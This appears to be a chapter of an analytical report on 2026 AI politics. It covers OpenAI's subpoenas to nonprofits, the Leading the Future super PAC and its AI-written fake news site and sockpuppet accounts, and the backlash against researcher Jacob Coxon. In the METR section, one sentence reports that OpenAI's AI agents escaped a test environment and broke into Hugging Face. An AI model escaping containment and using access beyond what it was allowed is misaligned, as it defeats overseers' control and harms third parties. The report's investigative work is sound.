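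OpenAI's questions about Musk are what a defendant with these counterclaims would ask, and Encode invited some of them by filing a brief. But the demand for everything about SB 53 is very hard to explain as a search for Musk's influence, because OpenAI could have limited it to Musk, as it did when asking about the open letter. Kwon answered that lawyers start with broad requests and then negotiate. That is often true, but Calvin says OpenAI did not respond when Encode objected.

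OpenAI most likely had a legitimate reason to ask about Musk and used it to demand far more than it needed, with little concern for the effect on small organisations. It is uncertain whether anyone at the company wanted to frighten them. A litigator told to find Musk's allies might have written the same requests without thinking about SB 53 as legislation.

Publicly suggesting that the groups were secretly working for Musk could discredit them by giving people a reason to ignore what they say about the restructuring. Kwon and O'Leary made the suggestion openly, without hiding a sponsor, and mostly phrased it as a question. The complaint against CANI went further by alleging hidden ties.

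The best evidence of motive would be OpenAI's instructions to its lawyers. The case for intimidation would be strong if the company's lobbyists helped choose the recipients or asked to see the documents about SB 53, and weak if the litigators worked alone from a list of people they suspected of helping Musk. But American law generally protects a client's confidential instructions to its lawyers, so these may stay secret even if someone sues. The letters between OpenAI's lawyers and the nonprofits' lawyers would be easier to publish and would show whether OpenAI ever offered to drop the request about SB 53.

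## Leading the Future and the 2026 elections

In August 2025, the same month OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future (LTF), a network of political groups that favours light regulation of AI under a single national law. The network centres on a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections but cannot give money to candidates or coordinate with them. LTF spent most of its money openly, on congressional races, but at least one of its contractors also attacked the industry's critics under invented names.

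### The network and its donors

Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto run Leading the Future. Moffatt heads the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory, and Vlasto is a Democratic operative. The group passes money to two other super PACs, American Mission, which supports Republicans, and Think Big, which supports Democrats. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, is a dark money group, meaning it does not have to name its donors. Before the nonprofit launched, Moffatt and Vlasto promised to "expose and challenge the misinformation being spread by ideological groups", according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. That could mean rebutting critics, discrediting them or both.

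Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave LTF $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Those gifts account for most of what LTF had raised by June 2026. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) put that total at more than $75 million, using a tally of federal filings. In April, the network had claimed more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The $140 million figure seems to have included pledges, including one the Brockmans never honoured, and may have included money for the nonprofit, which does not appear in the super PAC's filings.

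A rival network, Public First, launched a few months after LTF to counter its influence. It has a nonprofit, Public First Action, and three super PACs. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to one of the super PACs. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept, reported that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its money on elections. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported that the nonprofit sent nearly $10 million to Public First's Democratic super PAC in the second quarter. This may not have broken Anthropic's condition, because the nonprofit has other donors, but it does not have to name them, so outsiders cannot check. A large gift for one purpose also frees other money for elections.

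Despite their feud, both networks support some safeguards and rules to protect children online, according to an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office. They differ mainly over how far a federal standard should override state laws. Both depend heavily on money from AI, so the 2026 elections were partly a contest between companies and investors with different ideas about regulation, as one would expect from the economic argument.

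### The crypto industry's model

LTF copied the methods of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. According to Sledge, Fairshake built up a huge reserve of money, spent it against candidates who wanted regulation that crypto companies opposed, and supported friendly candidates in both parties. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake claimed credit almost immediately.

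Several people worked on both projects. Chris Lehane, now OpenAI's head of global affairs, is often credited with designing the crypto strategy, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. Vlasto was Fairshake's main spokesman. The crypto industry also had a supporters' group, Stand With Crypto, which graded candidates and organised visits to Congress. Build American AI's drive to recruit "advocates" seems to follow that model. It has claimed nearly a million "grassroots" supporters, recruited through extensive paid advertising. Some of them no doubt sincerely agree with the group, but the size of the list reflects the advertising budget at least as much as public opinion.

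Fairshake's advertisements did not need to mention cryptocurrency, because voters who do not care about an industry may still dislike a candidate for other reasons. LTF has used the same approach to praise candidates. Before the March primary in Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 airing an advertisement that called Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior" (Texas Tribune, 2026). The advertisement mentioned investment in technology to "defeat China" but did not explicitly mention AI.

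Spending millions to defeat one candidate makes more sense if it also influences other members of the House of Representatives, because the candidate would hold only one of its 435 votes. Suppose that 40 members are considering sponsoring an AI bill, and that a colleague's defeat lowers each member's chance of doing so by 10 percentage points. The campaign then deters four sponsors on average, as well as removing one. But the members have to know who paid, so a network that wants to frighten legislators has a reason to act openly, whereas a company that wants to damage a researcher's reputation usually has a reason to hide its role.

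### How close OpenAI was

OpenAI says it has never funded LTF, though its president, Brockman, has. Lehane took part in early discussions about the super PAC with Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Obsolete, a newsletter critical of OpenAI. An OpenAI spokesperson told Transformer that Lehane gave advice while others were setting up LTF in 2025 but no longer plays any part in it. People in AI policy believe that Lehane picked Vlasto to help run it. Neither OpenAI nor LTF denied this when Transformer asked, which is weak evidence that it is true.

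OpenAI said in a post on 1 June 2026 that Brockman had acted in a personal capacity and that the company did not direct LTF or have "visibility into their operations". It added, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company’s views."

Nathan Leamer, the director of Build American AI, had given Transformer a different account a month earlier. On 3 May he texted that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". Asked later who did what, he wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say" but dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto, whose super PAC funded his group. LTF's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, replied that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made the decisions. OpenAI said neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it.

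Leamer may have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. If LTF passed some of Brockman's $25 million to Build American AI, Leamer could reasonably have considered him a funder, and OpenAI could still truthfully say that Brockman had never donated to the nonprofit. This would explain why Leamer called OpenAI a funder, but not why he said the corporate funders "have a say". He ran one of the groups, so his description deserves some weight, although he also said he was not the person the funders talked to.

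A super PAC has to name its donors, so a direct gift from OpenAI to LTF would appear in public filings, but a gift to Build American AI would not. The network's positions on two state measures may also reflect OpenAI's influence. Build American AI endorsed SB 315, an Illinois AI safety bill, after OpenAI did, and LTF supported New York's RAISE Act, which OpenAI had also praised. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed both measures. LTF may have listened to OpenAI rather than to its biggest donors, or it may have wanted to look more moderate after months of bad publicity.

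The distinction between OpenAI and its president has mattered little in Washington. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what LTF wants. If he is right, OpenAI became known for positions it says it did not hold, and LTF gained authority from being associated with OpenAI, which LTF says did not fund it.

Brockman's gift is public, which is the strongest kind of evidence that he funded the network. OpenAI itself has only a documented link to the network, through Brockman and Lehane. Neither the gift nor the link shows that Brockman or anyone at OpenAI ordered the attacks on critics described below. Lehane has said he disliked some of LTF's tactics.

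### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act and became LTF's best-known target. In June 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. LTF spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million backing him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

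LTF's role is easy to establish because super PACs report their spending, but its effect is much harder to judge. Bores lost even though his supporters spent nearly twice as much as LTF did, and voters had many other reasons to prefer Lasher. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, who pointed out that LTF had not celebrated and said, "I think they know they were not responsible for it." But Calvin opposes LTF, and LTF could have stayed quiet for other reasons, such as to avoid drawing attention to an unpopular campaign.

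LTF gained little on policy. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and LTF endorsed the RAISE Act in 2026 after spending millions against Bores, one of its authors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing The Intercept, quotes Bores as saying that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The best commercial reason for the campaign is therefore deterrence. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, told WIRED that LTF wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. This is an opponent's reading, but it fits the model LTF took from Fairshake.

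### Payments for videos about China

In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video supporting Build American AI's message about China. Lorenz knew about the campaign because someone had offered her money to take part. An employee of SM4, the agency running it, said the aim was to subtly shift public debate by presenting Chinese AI as a serious risk to Americans. The agency said it reported directly to Vlasto, according to Transformer's account of Lorenz's work. OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate affiliation with LTF or Build American AI and had given them no funding or other support.

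This is good evidence of paid messaging, because it comes from the agency and from a person who received the offer. It is not evidence of an effort to discredit critics, since a video can exaggerate the threat from China without mentioning anyone who criticises American AI companies. Groups that favour stricter rules have also paid influencers.

The price shows how cheap such work is. The $8 million that LTF spent against Bores would have bought 1,600 videos.

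### Acutus and its invented reporters

In April 2026, Calvin received an email from a "Michael Chen", who said he was a reporter for The Wire by Acutus and wanted comments on a Tennessee AI bill. The email gave the title of an article that Chen had supposedly not yet written, and offered to send questions only in writing. Calvin forwarded it to Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, who published his findings in the newsletter Model Republic (*The reporters at this news site are AI bots*).

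Acutus had launched on 29 December 2025 and published 94 articles in under four months, with no bylines or named editors. Johnston ran them through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It classified 69 per cent as entirely AI-generated, 28 per cent as partly so, and three articles as human-written. Detectors make mistakes, but Johnston also found supporting evidence in the site's own code, including a form with a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and references to an "AI interviewer". When the site's software reviewed a draft, an editor typically took 44 seconds to deal with all the problems it flagged and published the article ten seconds later. The software still listed 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision.

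About 15 per cent of the articles on Acutus, or roughly 14, were about AI. Others favoured drug makers, the crypto lobby and several Republican candidates for the Senate. The AI articles criticised state regulation, cast doubt on Anthropic and attacked some of the industry's critics. One was about John Sherman, a former broadcaster who campaigns on AI risk and had suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the danger. Acutus could fairly have reported and criticised that remark, but the article also named the clients of Sherman's unrelated video business and claimed that Acutus had asked each of them whether they would keep working with him. Like Syngenta's idea of investigating Tyrone Hayes's wife, this put pressure on a critic without answering what he had said.

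Johnston could not prove who ran Acutus. He noticed that only four posts on X had linked to the site, and that Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. Acutus had quoted Hynes as an expert, and its articles often suited Novus's clients, which included Moffatt's firm, Targeted Victory. Johnston concluded that LTF, which he called "OpenAI's super PAC", appeared to be funding Acutus.

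His conclusion required that Novus ran the site, that Targeted Victory used Novus for this work, and that LTF's money paid for it. If each was 80 per cent likely and independent of the others, there would be only about a 50 per cent chance that all three were true. LTF then said that it had not known about Acutus and did not use it, but that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge". It said it had ended the vendor's contract. This strengthened part of his case by showing that a contractor of LTF did use the site, but it remains unclear who chose the targets or whether LTF paid for any particular article.

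Johnston is a critic of OpenAI. The company had subpoenaed him the year before, and he says an anonymous account linked to the same political network had targeted him. He had reasons to want to find a link to OpenAI, and his headline connected the company to Acutus more firmly than his evidence did. However, anyone could inspect the code he described, and LTF's statement confirmed part of what he had inferred.

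Acutus had almost no influence. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) called it a "dismal failure" with hardly any readers, and by August it had published nothing since the exposure. Its emails may have mattered more than its articles. Harvard professor Joseph Fuller gave Acutus his views on hiring and wrote that he was pleased to share them with "independent journalists".

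### Two accounts on opposite sides

Lorenz and Johnston later investigated two anonymous X accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides of the debate about AI's dangers, and connected both to Build American AI. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI. "John Doomer" posed as one of those people and made them look dangerous or absurd. He claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than a year away, compared Sam Altman to a caterpillar that wears the bodies of its victims, and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage their data centres' cooling.

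The group soon admitted that an outside vendor was behind several anonymous accounts that the two had exposed, according to Transformer. A few days earlier, OpenAI had said in its 1 June post that political groups working on AI should not use astroturfing.

These accounts are the clearest case of discrediting in LTF's network. They ridiculed a group of people instead of answering their arguments, and "John Doomer" was an invented member of that group. The public did not know who was paying, and one camp controlled both sides of an apparent quarrel. Some of the posts read like jokes, and the vendor may have meant the account as a parody, but someone who saw a single post could not have known that. Nothing published so far shows whether anyone at Build American AI approved the posts or knew about them in advance. The vendor's contract and its messages to Build American AI would settle this.

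Johnston also found sexualised bot accounts boosting posts from groups in the network. This is much weaker evidence, because anyone can buy bots, and bots often promote posts without the author's knowledge.

### The attack on Altman's home

After an attack on Altman's home, several figures associated with LTF blamed the inflammatory language of AI's critics. Acutus similarly blamed journalists and grassroots organisers for violence against OpenAI.

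Critics of the safety movement can reasonably object to violent language, including remarks like Sherman's. Blaming the movement for a crime requires knowing what the attacker had read and whether it influenced him. Even then, one person's reaction would be weak evidence about the thousands of others who share a belief about AI. A warning that AI could kill many people may be correct even if it inspires someone to commit a crime.

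The "John Doomer" account makes the people who blamed AI's critics for the attack look worse. Two weeks before the attack, the account answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". Anyone who cited that post as an example of safety advocates' beliefs would have been citing an account connected to Build American AI. There is no evidence that the post influenced the attacker, or that the people who blamed the critics knew who ran the account.

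### Contractors and what their clients know

LTF blamed a vendor for Acutus, Build American AI blamed a vendor for the anonymous accounts, and an agency recruited the influencers. Plagiarism Today acknowledges that LTF and OpenAI may have been telling the truth when they distanced themselves from Acutus, because political operations often put so many firms between the donor and the work that the donor knows very little about it. Donors can choose to remain ignorant because it is convenient. A donor's denial can therefore be honest even when the donor's money pays for attacks.

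The network's financial accounts make its contractors harder to trace. According to Bot Mutiny, The Intercept found that LTF had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. Nobody has connected those payments to Acutus or the anonymous accounts.

### Legislators and other critics

The campaign against Bores cost far more than the attacks on people outside politics, but it is less useful as evidence of an effort to discredit critics. Voters have to judge a candidate's character because they are choosing someone to make decisions on hundreds of subjects. An advertisement about Bores's past could be relevant even if it never mentioned AI. Candidates also expect opposition, and federal filings name the committees that pay for it.

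Sherman and Calvin were not running for office. People can judge an argument about AI risk without knowing who the clients of Sherman's video business are, and readers of Acutus could not have learned from any filing that one of LTF's contractors was using the site. These attacks look much more like those in the histories of lead and atrazine, though on a smaller scale. Even so, the people named were mostly campaigners, and there is no public evidence that LTF's network planned a campaign against an individual scientist, as Syngenta did against Hayes. The anonymous accounts came closest, because the label "doomer" also covers many researchers.

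The difference in cost fits the prediction that political spending is much larger than spending on personal attacks. But anonymous accounts are very cheap, so attacks that cost little may still have been important to the people who ordered them.

### What each side spent

Published totals for the elections vary widely because they cover different things. Bloomberg, in an article that NDTV Profit republished, reported at least $54 million for LTF and more than $63 million for Public First, which supplied its own figure. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* relays a TechCrunch count that covered LTF's primaries. The Intercept took its numbers from federal records before the election was over.

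| Count | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | LTF, whole midterm campaign | at least $54 million |
| Bloomberg | Public First, whole midterm campaign | more than $63 million |
| TechCrunch | LTF, primaries | $27.4 million |
| WIRED | LTF, general election | about $10 million |
| The Intercept | Both networks, primaries | $50.7 million |
| Tech Influence Watch | AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |

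TechCrunch's and WIRED's figures add up to about $37 million for LTF, some $17 million less than Bloomberg's total. Part of the difference is probably spending on races outside Congress, such as the more than $2 million LTF spent on advertisements for Byron Donalds, a candidate for governor of Florida. Some may be overheads or issue advertising.

Public First's own total of $63 million is harder to explain. Subtracting LTF's $27.4 million from The Intercept's figure for primaries leaves about $23 million for Public First, and Politico found that both networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most general elections. The total may therefore include advertising by Public First's nonprofit and money passed to other committees, such as $3 million to one supporting Scott Wiener. Until someone itemises it, the total is best read as all of Public First's election-related spending,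 not as direct spending on candidates.

The counts for the Bores primary are closer. Bloomberg's figures of $8 million and $15 million total $23 million, and The Intercept found $21.3 million. By either count, the primary took more than 40 per cent of what the two networks spent on all primaries. Other groups with money from technology were larger. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, and Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit backed by the White House adviser David Sacks, does not have to report its spending the way a super PAC does.

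### The November results

By Bloomberg's count, LTF supported 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won, with two races still undecided, while 10 of Public First's 17 candidates won. Most of LTF's candidates were going to win anyway, so its much higher win rate is weak evidence that it was more effective. As early as the March primaries, Veronica Irwin wrote in Transformer that LTF was "claiming sure-fire winners as its own".

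The success rate is weak evidence that LTF's spending affected the results. In a hypothetical case where 40 of the 48 candidates each had a 98 per cent chance of winning before LTF spent anything, and the other eight each had a 25 per cent chance, about 41 would win on average even if the money had no effect.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Fairshake's claim of a 92 per cent success rate hid this difference. The crypto industry also spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. Crypto super PACs spent more than $170 million of their roughly $260 million on the midterms, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

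The candidate LTF backed most heavily in a competitive general election also lost. Two super PACs linked to LTF spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, whose Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Bloomberg reported a figure of more than $4.1 million, and a lower figure of about $2 million covers American Mission alone. American Mission also spent more than $500,000 each on Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who both lost.

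These defeats do not show that the money was useless or harmful. Democrats did unusually well across the country, and in the closest races most Republicans supported by either network lost, according to a Fortune tally cited by Stan. Public First's results are just as hard to interpret. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major state AI laws in California and Colorado, won seats with its help but might have won without it.

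In a safe seat, where the same party always wins, the primary decides who goes to Congress, so money spent on it can change the outcome. LTF told TechCrunch that it concentrated on primaries partly to influence how candidates approached AI policy. Donating to a candidate who is certain to win may also make them more willing to listen to the donor later. So far the benefit to LTF looks uncertain. Donalds came out in favour of state AI regulations that LTF's funders opposed, and Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat among those LTF helped most, called for "federal guardrails".

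### Brockman's second $25 million

LTF had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026, but the second half never came. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June, Brockman told OpenAI staff in a Slack message that he felt "terrible" about how much of a distraction LTF had become and had no plans to give more. The New York Times made the message public on 30 September. Politico's figure of $50 million for the Brockmans' political spending is consistent with this, because they had also given $25 million to a super PAC supporting Donald Trump.

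Employees had put a good deal of pressure on the company. They challenged Lehane about LTF at a tense meeting in May, shortly before OpenAI published its post, and in July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credited the staff with Brockman's retreat, as did Guardrails Alliance, which had an interest in that explanation. Bloomberg linked the pressure to the aftermath of the Bores race. But Brockman sent his message about ten days after OpenAI's post of 1 June, before New Yorkers voted, so Bores's defeat cannot have caused the decision. The second gift had been due in the first quarter, before Johnston exposed Acutus, so Brockman may already have been having doubts, or he may simply have been slow to pay.

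This fits the earlier argument that fear of upsetting staff restrains AI companies. The employees' $200,000 was too little to counter $25 million in an election, but their unhappiness mattered to a president who worked with them every day.

*OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that about 100 Democratic campaign workers had urged their party's leaders to refuse LTF's money. In October the investor Ron Conway, LTF's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again, and Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If LTF's methods drove Brockman away, they cost LTF three times what it had spent against Bores, and backlash would be the largest of the costs in the economic model.

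LTF still had just over $20 million after the election and said it would spend again in 2028. It can get much of what it wants without a majority in Congress, because 41 senators can be enough to block a bill. Hunt, its spokesman, said after the results that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

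## The reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation in autumn 2026

On the evening of 8 September 2026, eight weeks before the midterm elections, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI might kill everyone. Over the next three weeks, investors, political groups, conservative newspapers, the Defense Department and President Trump attacked him or people who shared his worries. Leading the Future's contractors had worked under invented names, but most of the prominent attackers this time used their own, so it is fairly easy to find out who took part. Their motives are harder to establish because many had political and personal reasons as well as financial ones.

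### What Coxon said and what he gave up

Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said that many people at OpenAI did not understand the stakes, and that people at Anthropic did understand them but felt they must win the race because nobody else would behave responsibly. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he later told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction. He feared a future system that could improve itself faster than people could supervise it, and suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable.

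Coxon released no documents. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but worried about what it would do under more pressure. Anyone could dispute that forecast without knowing him. But he also claimed that senior people in AI expressed fear in private. Readers had to take this on trust, so questions about his honesty were relevant.

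Coxon had decent evidence in his favour. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly agreed with him the same evening. Coxon also had no Anthropic shares whose value he could try to raise, because he had worked there for only four months and staff must stay for six before they own any. He did still hold shares in OpenAI.

amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter article hostile to Coxon's supporters, counted more than 123 million views in the first 24 hours. A US senator cited the thread within 15 hours and a governor within 16. By 25 September the count had reached 173 million, so about 70 per cent of the views came on the first day. X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, which means far fewer people actually read it. Still, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, were soon calling for action, as Ough (2026) reported in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*.

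### From one thread to the president

The first influential attack came from Parker Thayer, an investigative researcher. He noticed that several of the first accounts to share Coxon's thread belonged to AI risk campaigners, and that some donors to their organisations had also invested in Anthropic. He called it the start of "a VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. Elon Musk replied that someone had long been laying the groundwork for this "psy op".

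On 11 September PJ Media's *The Birth of a Panic* (2026) took up Thayer's thread and grouped Coxon's warning with supposed panics such as climate change and COVID. A day later the hosts of the *All-In* podcast, all venture capitalists, discussed whether the thread was a "Doomer Psyop", according to L'ADN's *Le tweet de Jacob Coxon, une vaste opération de manipulation ?*. One host, the Trump adviser David Sacks, argued that somebody had arranged the publicity in advance.

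The government joined in on Monday 14 September. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Hours later he telephoned an *All-In* event, where Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, put him on speakerphone. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Trump told Huang, "The whole thing is a hoax." In another post, quoted in Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), Trump compared people who warn about AI with people who warn about climate change, and promised that the public would soon find out the critics were working for people who did not have America's interests at heart.

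Around the same time, a Defense Department account on X posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House shared it. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Hegseth's complaint closely resembles his department's earlier quarrel with Anthropic over military use of the company's models, so the Pentagon had a grievance of its own before Coxon resigned. By 17 September the posts had become a regular meme campaign with effective altruists as the enemy, as Gold (2026) described in *Behind the Trump administration’s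 pro-AI meme campaign*.

The New York Post called effective altruism a "wacky cult", and the Daily Caller called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel". Yáñez-Richards (2026) reported in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* that Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism.

Few of these attacks mentioned what Coxon had said about self-improving systems. Calling effective altruism a cult has no bearing on whether people could control such a system.

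The charges predated Coxon's resignation. Days earlier, Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* had linked effective altruists to a paid protest campaign and quoted a sceptic who called it astroturfing. The resignation gave people who already held this view a reason to repeat it and a much larger audience.

### Why METR became a target

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, published a 91-page investigation of the attack with Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Their report gave lawmakers a documented incident to discuss, which was harder to dismiss as speculation than a forecast of extinction.

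After Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that called for slower development and independent auditors of AI models. This made METR more important because it was an obvious candidate to do the auditing. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* described METR and its founder, Beth Barnes, as part of a premeditated effort to win public support for a slowdown.

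If METR is to judge whether Anthropic's models are safe, the public should know whether the two organisations share donors or friends. Bank auditors have to answer similar questions. But these ties have very little bearing on the Hugging Face report, because OpenAI had itself disclosed the break-in and held the records that could show any mistakes in the report. The report also embarrassed OpenAI, so it is weak evidence for the theory that METR serves the leading laboratories.

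### The memo in the White House

In the week of 21 September, a memo about effective altruism began to circulate inside the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that a political adviser to Trump who did not work in the White House had written it. The adviser wrote that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living" and "possible machine minds over Americans". The adviser named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the network, and called their links to it "The Anthropic knot".

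Yáñez-Richards later attributed the word "globalist" to the memo, but Axios had quoted it from an unnamed source close to the administration, who said Amodei embodied a "globalist approach to innovation" that ran counter to the president's agenda.

Parts of the memo have a basis in fact. Daniela Amodei's husband ran a philanthropy that funded AI safety. Some effective altruists argue that shrimp matter morally, and the movement holds that a stranger abroad has as strong a claim to help as a neighbour. But the memo's word "over" distorts these views, since someone who thinks shrimp can suffer need not value them above families. The memo also mentioned abortion, veganism and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, a former donor to the movement, without tying any of them directly to Dario Amodei. He says he is not an effective altruist, although Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective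 altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report, describes him as widely considered a key figure in the movement's early days.

This is clearly an attempt to discredit the critics. It describes what kind of people they are without addressing whether their warnings are correct. It is less clear why anyone would write it for the White House, which was already publicly attacking effective altruism.

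One possible answer is that Trump's staff disagreed about AI safeguards. According to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had been meeting other officials almost daily to discuss safeguards. Bessent worried that AI-led cyberattacks could damage the banks. In May, Sacks had persuaded Trump to scrap an order for longer government reviews of AI models, and Wiles and Bessent then got Trump to sign a weaker version. A memo that made safety look like a concern of strange Californians would have helped Sacks's side. Axios reported that the memo's author wrote it with Trump in mind, which is consistent with this explanation but does not show that the author meant to influence the argument over safeguards.

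No company is known to have paid for the memo. It came from a political adviser in the weeks before an election, so party politics is the simplest explanation. If the adviser also had clients in the AI industry, the commercial explanation would be much more plausible.

### Johnston's study of the posts

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published in Model Republic on 25 September, Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was driving the reaction on X. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts, and identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability laws could take the place of new regulation. Versions of these arguments had long circulated, but posts using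 each of the nine increased sharply immediately after Coxon resigned.

Johnston attributed much of the activity to an overlapping web of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and political operatives. He named Leading the Future, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast and Alliance for the Future, a dark money group that opposes AI regulation. He also named Innovation Council Action, a political group with Sacks's blessing that planned to spend more than $100 million on Republicans in the midterms, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. Other frequent posters had no known ties to the industry, including Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger", and Jim Stewartson, a left-wing commentator who dismisses fears about AI as industry hype.

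Johnston's method makes it hard to tell the industry's share of the attacks. He chose the accounts because they had taken part, and people whose job is to influence AI policy post about it much more often than other people do. Suppose 2,000 accounts attacked AI's critics that month. Fifty belonged to people with industry ties and posted 60 attacks each, while the other 1,950 posted three each. A researcher who studied only the 50 busiest accounts would attribute all the attacks to the industry, when it had written 3,000 of the 8,850 posts, or about a third. Counting posts could also understate the industry's influence, because an Andreessen Horowitz partner may reach more readers with one post than a hundred ordinary users do.

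The jump in hostile posts after 8 September is weak evidence of coordination. A thread with more than 100 million views will produce angry replies whether or not anyone organises them. If hostile posts would jump 95 per cent of the time with a campaign and 90 per cent without one, seeing a jump should raise an undecided person's estimate of the chance of a campaign from 50 per cent to only 51. Knowing how much posts in favour of AI safety rose in the same days would help. If both rose tenfold, the hostile posts were part of a larger argument.

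The sorting could also have exaggerated the jump. Software that looks for "doomer cult" can easily pick up posts that quote the phrase to mock it, and those posts would also have increased once the phrase became common. Someone could check a few hundred randomly chosen posts by hand to see how often this happened. And the claim about liability laws is a policy argument, which people can make without attacking anybody.

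Johnston is also a party to this dispute. He learned where to look from his work on Acutus and the anonymous accounts, but that work also gave him a reason to expect another campaign. To his credit, he reported the posters who did not fit his theory and acknowledged that well-funded groups are also trying to spread warnings about AI.

He found that people with a financial or professional interest took a large part in the backlash. This is credible because the accounts are public and anyone can look up their owners' employers. In most cases this is a documented link, the middle grade of evidence. His suggestion that the industry coordinated the attacks needs different evidence, because investors who agree with each other, listen to the same podcast and read each other's posts would produce much the same graphs as investors following a plan.

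Johnston's reasoning is also similar to Thayer's. Thayer inferred an operation because people with shared donors promoted Coxon's thread, while Johnston suspected one because people with shared employers and investors attacked it. Anyone who finds one of these inferences convincing has reason to take the other seriously.

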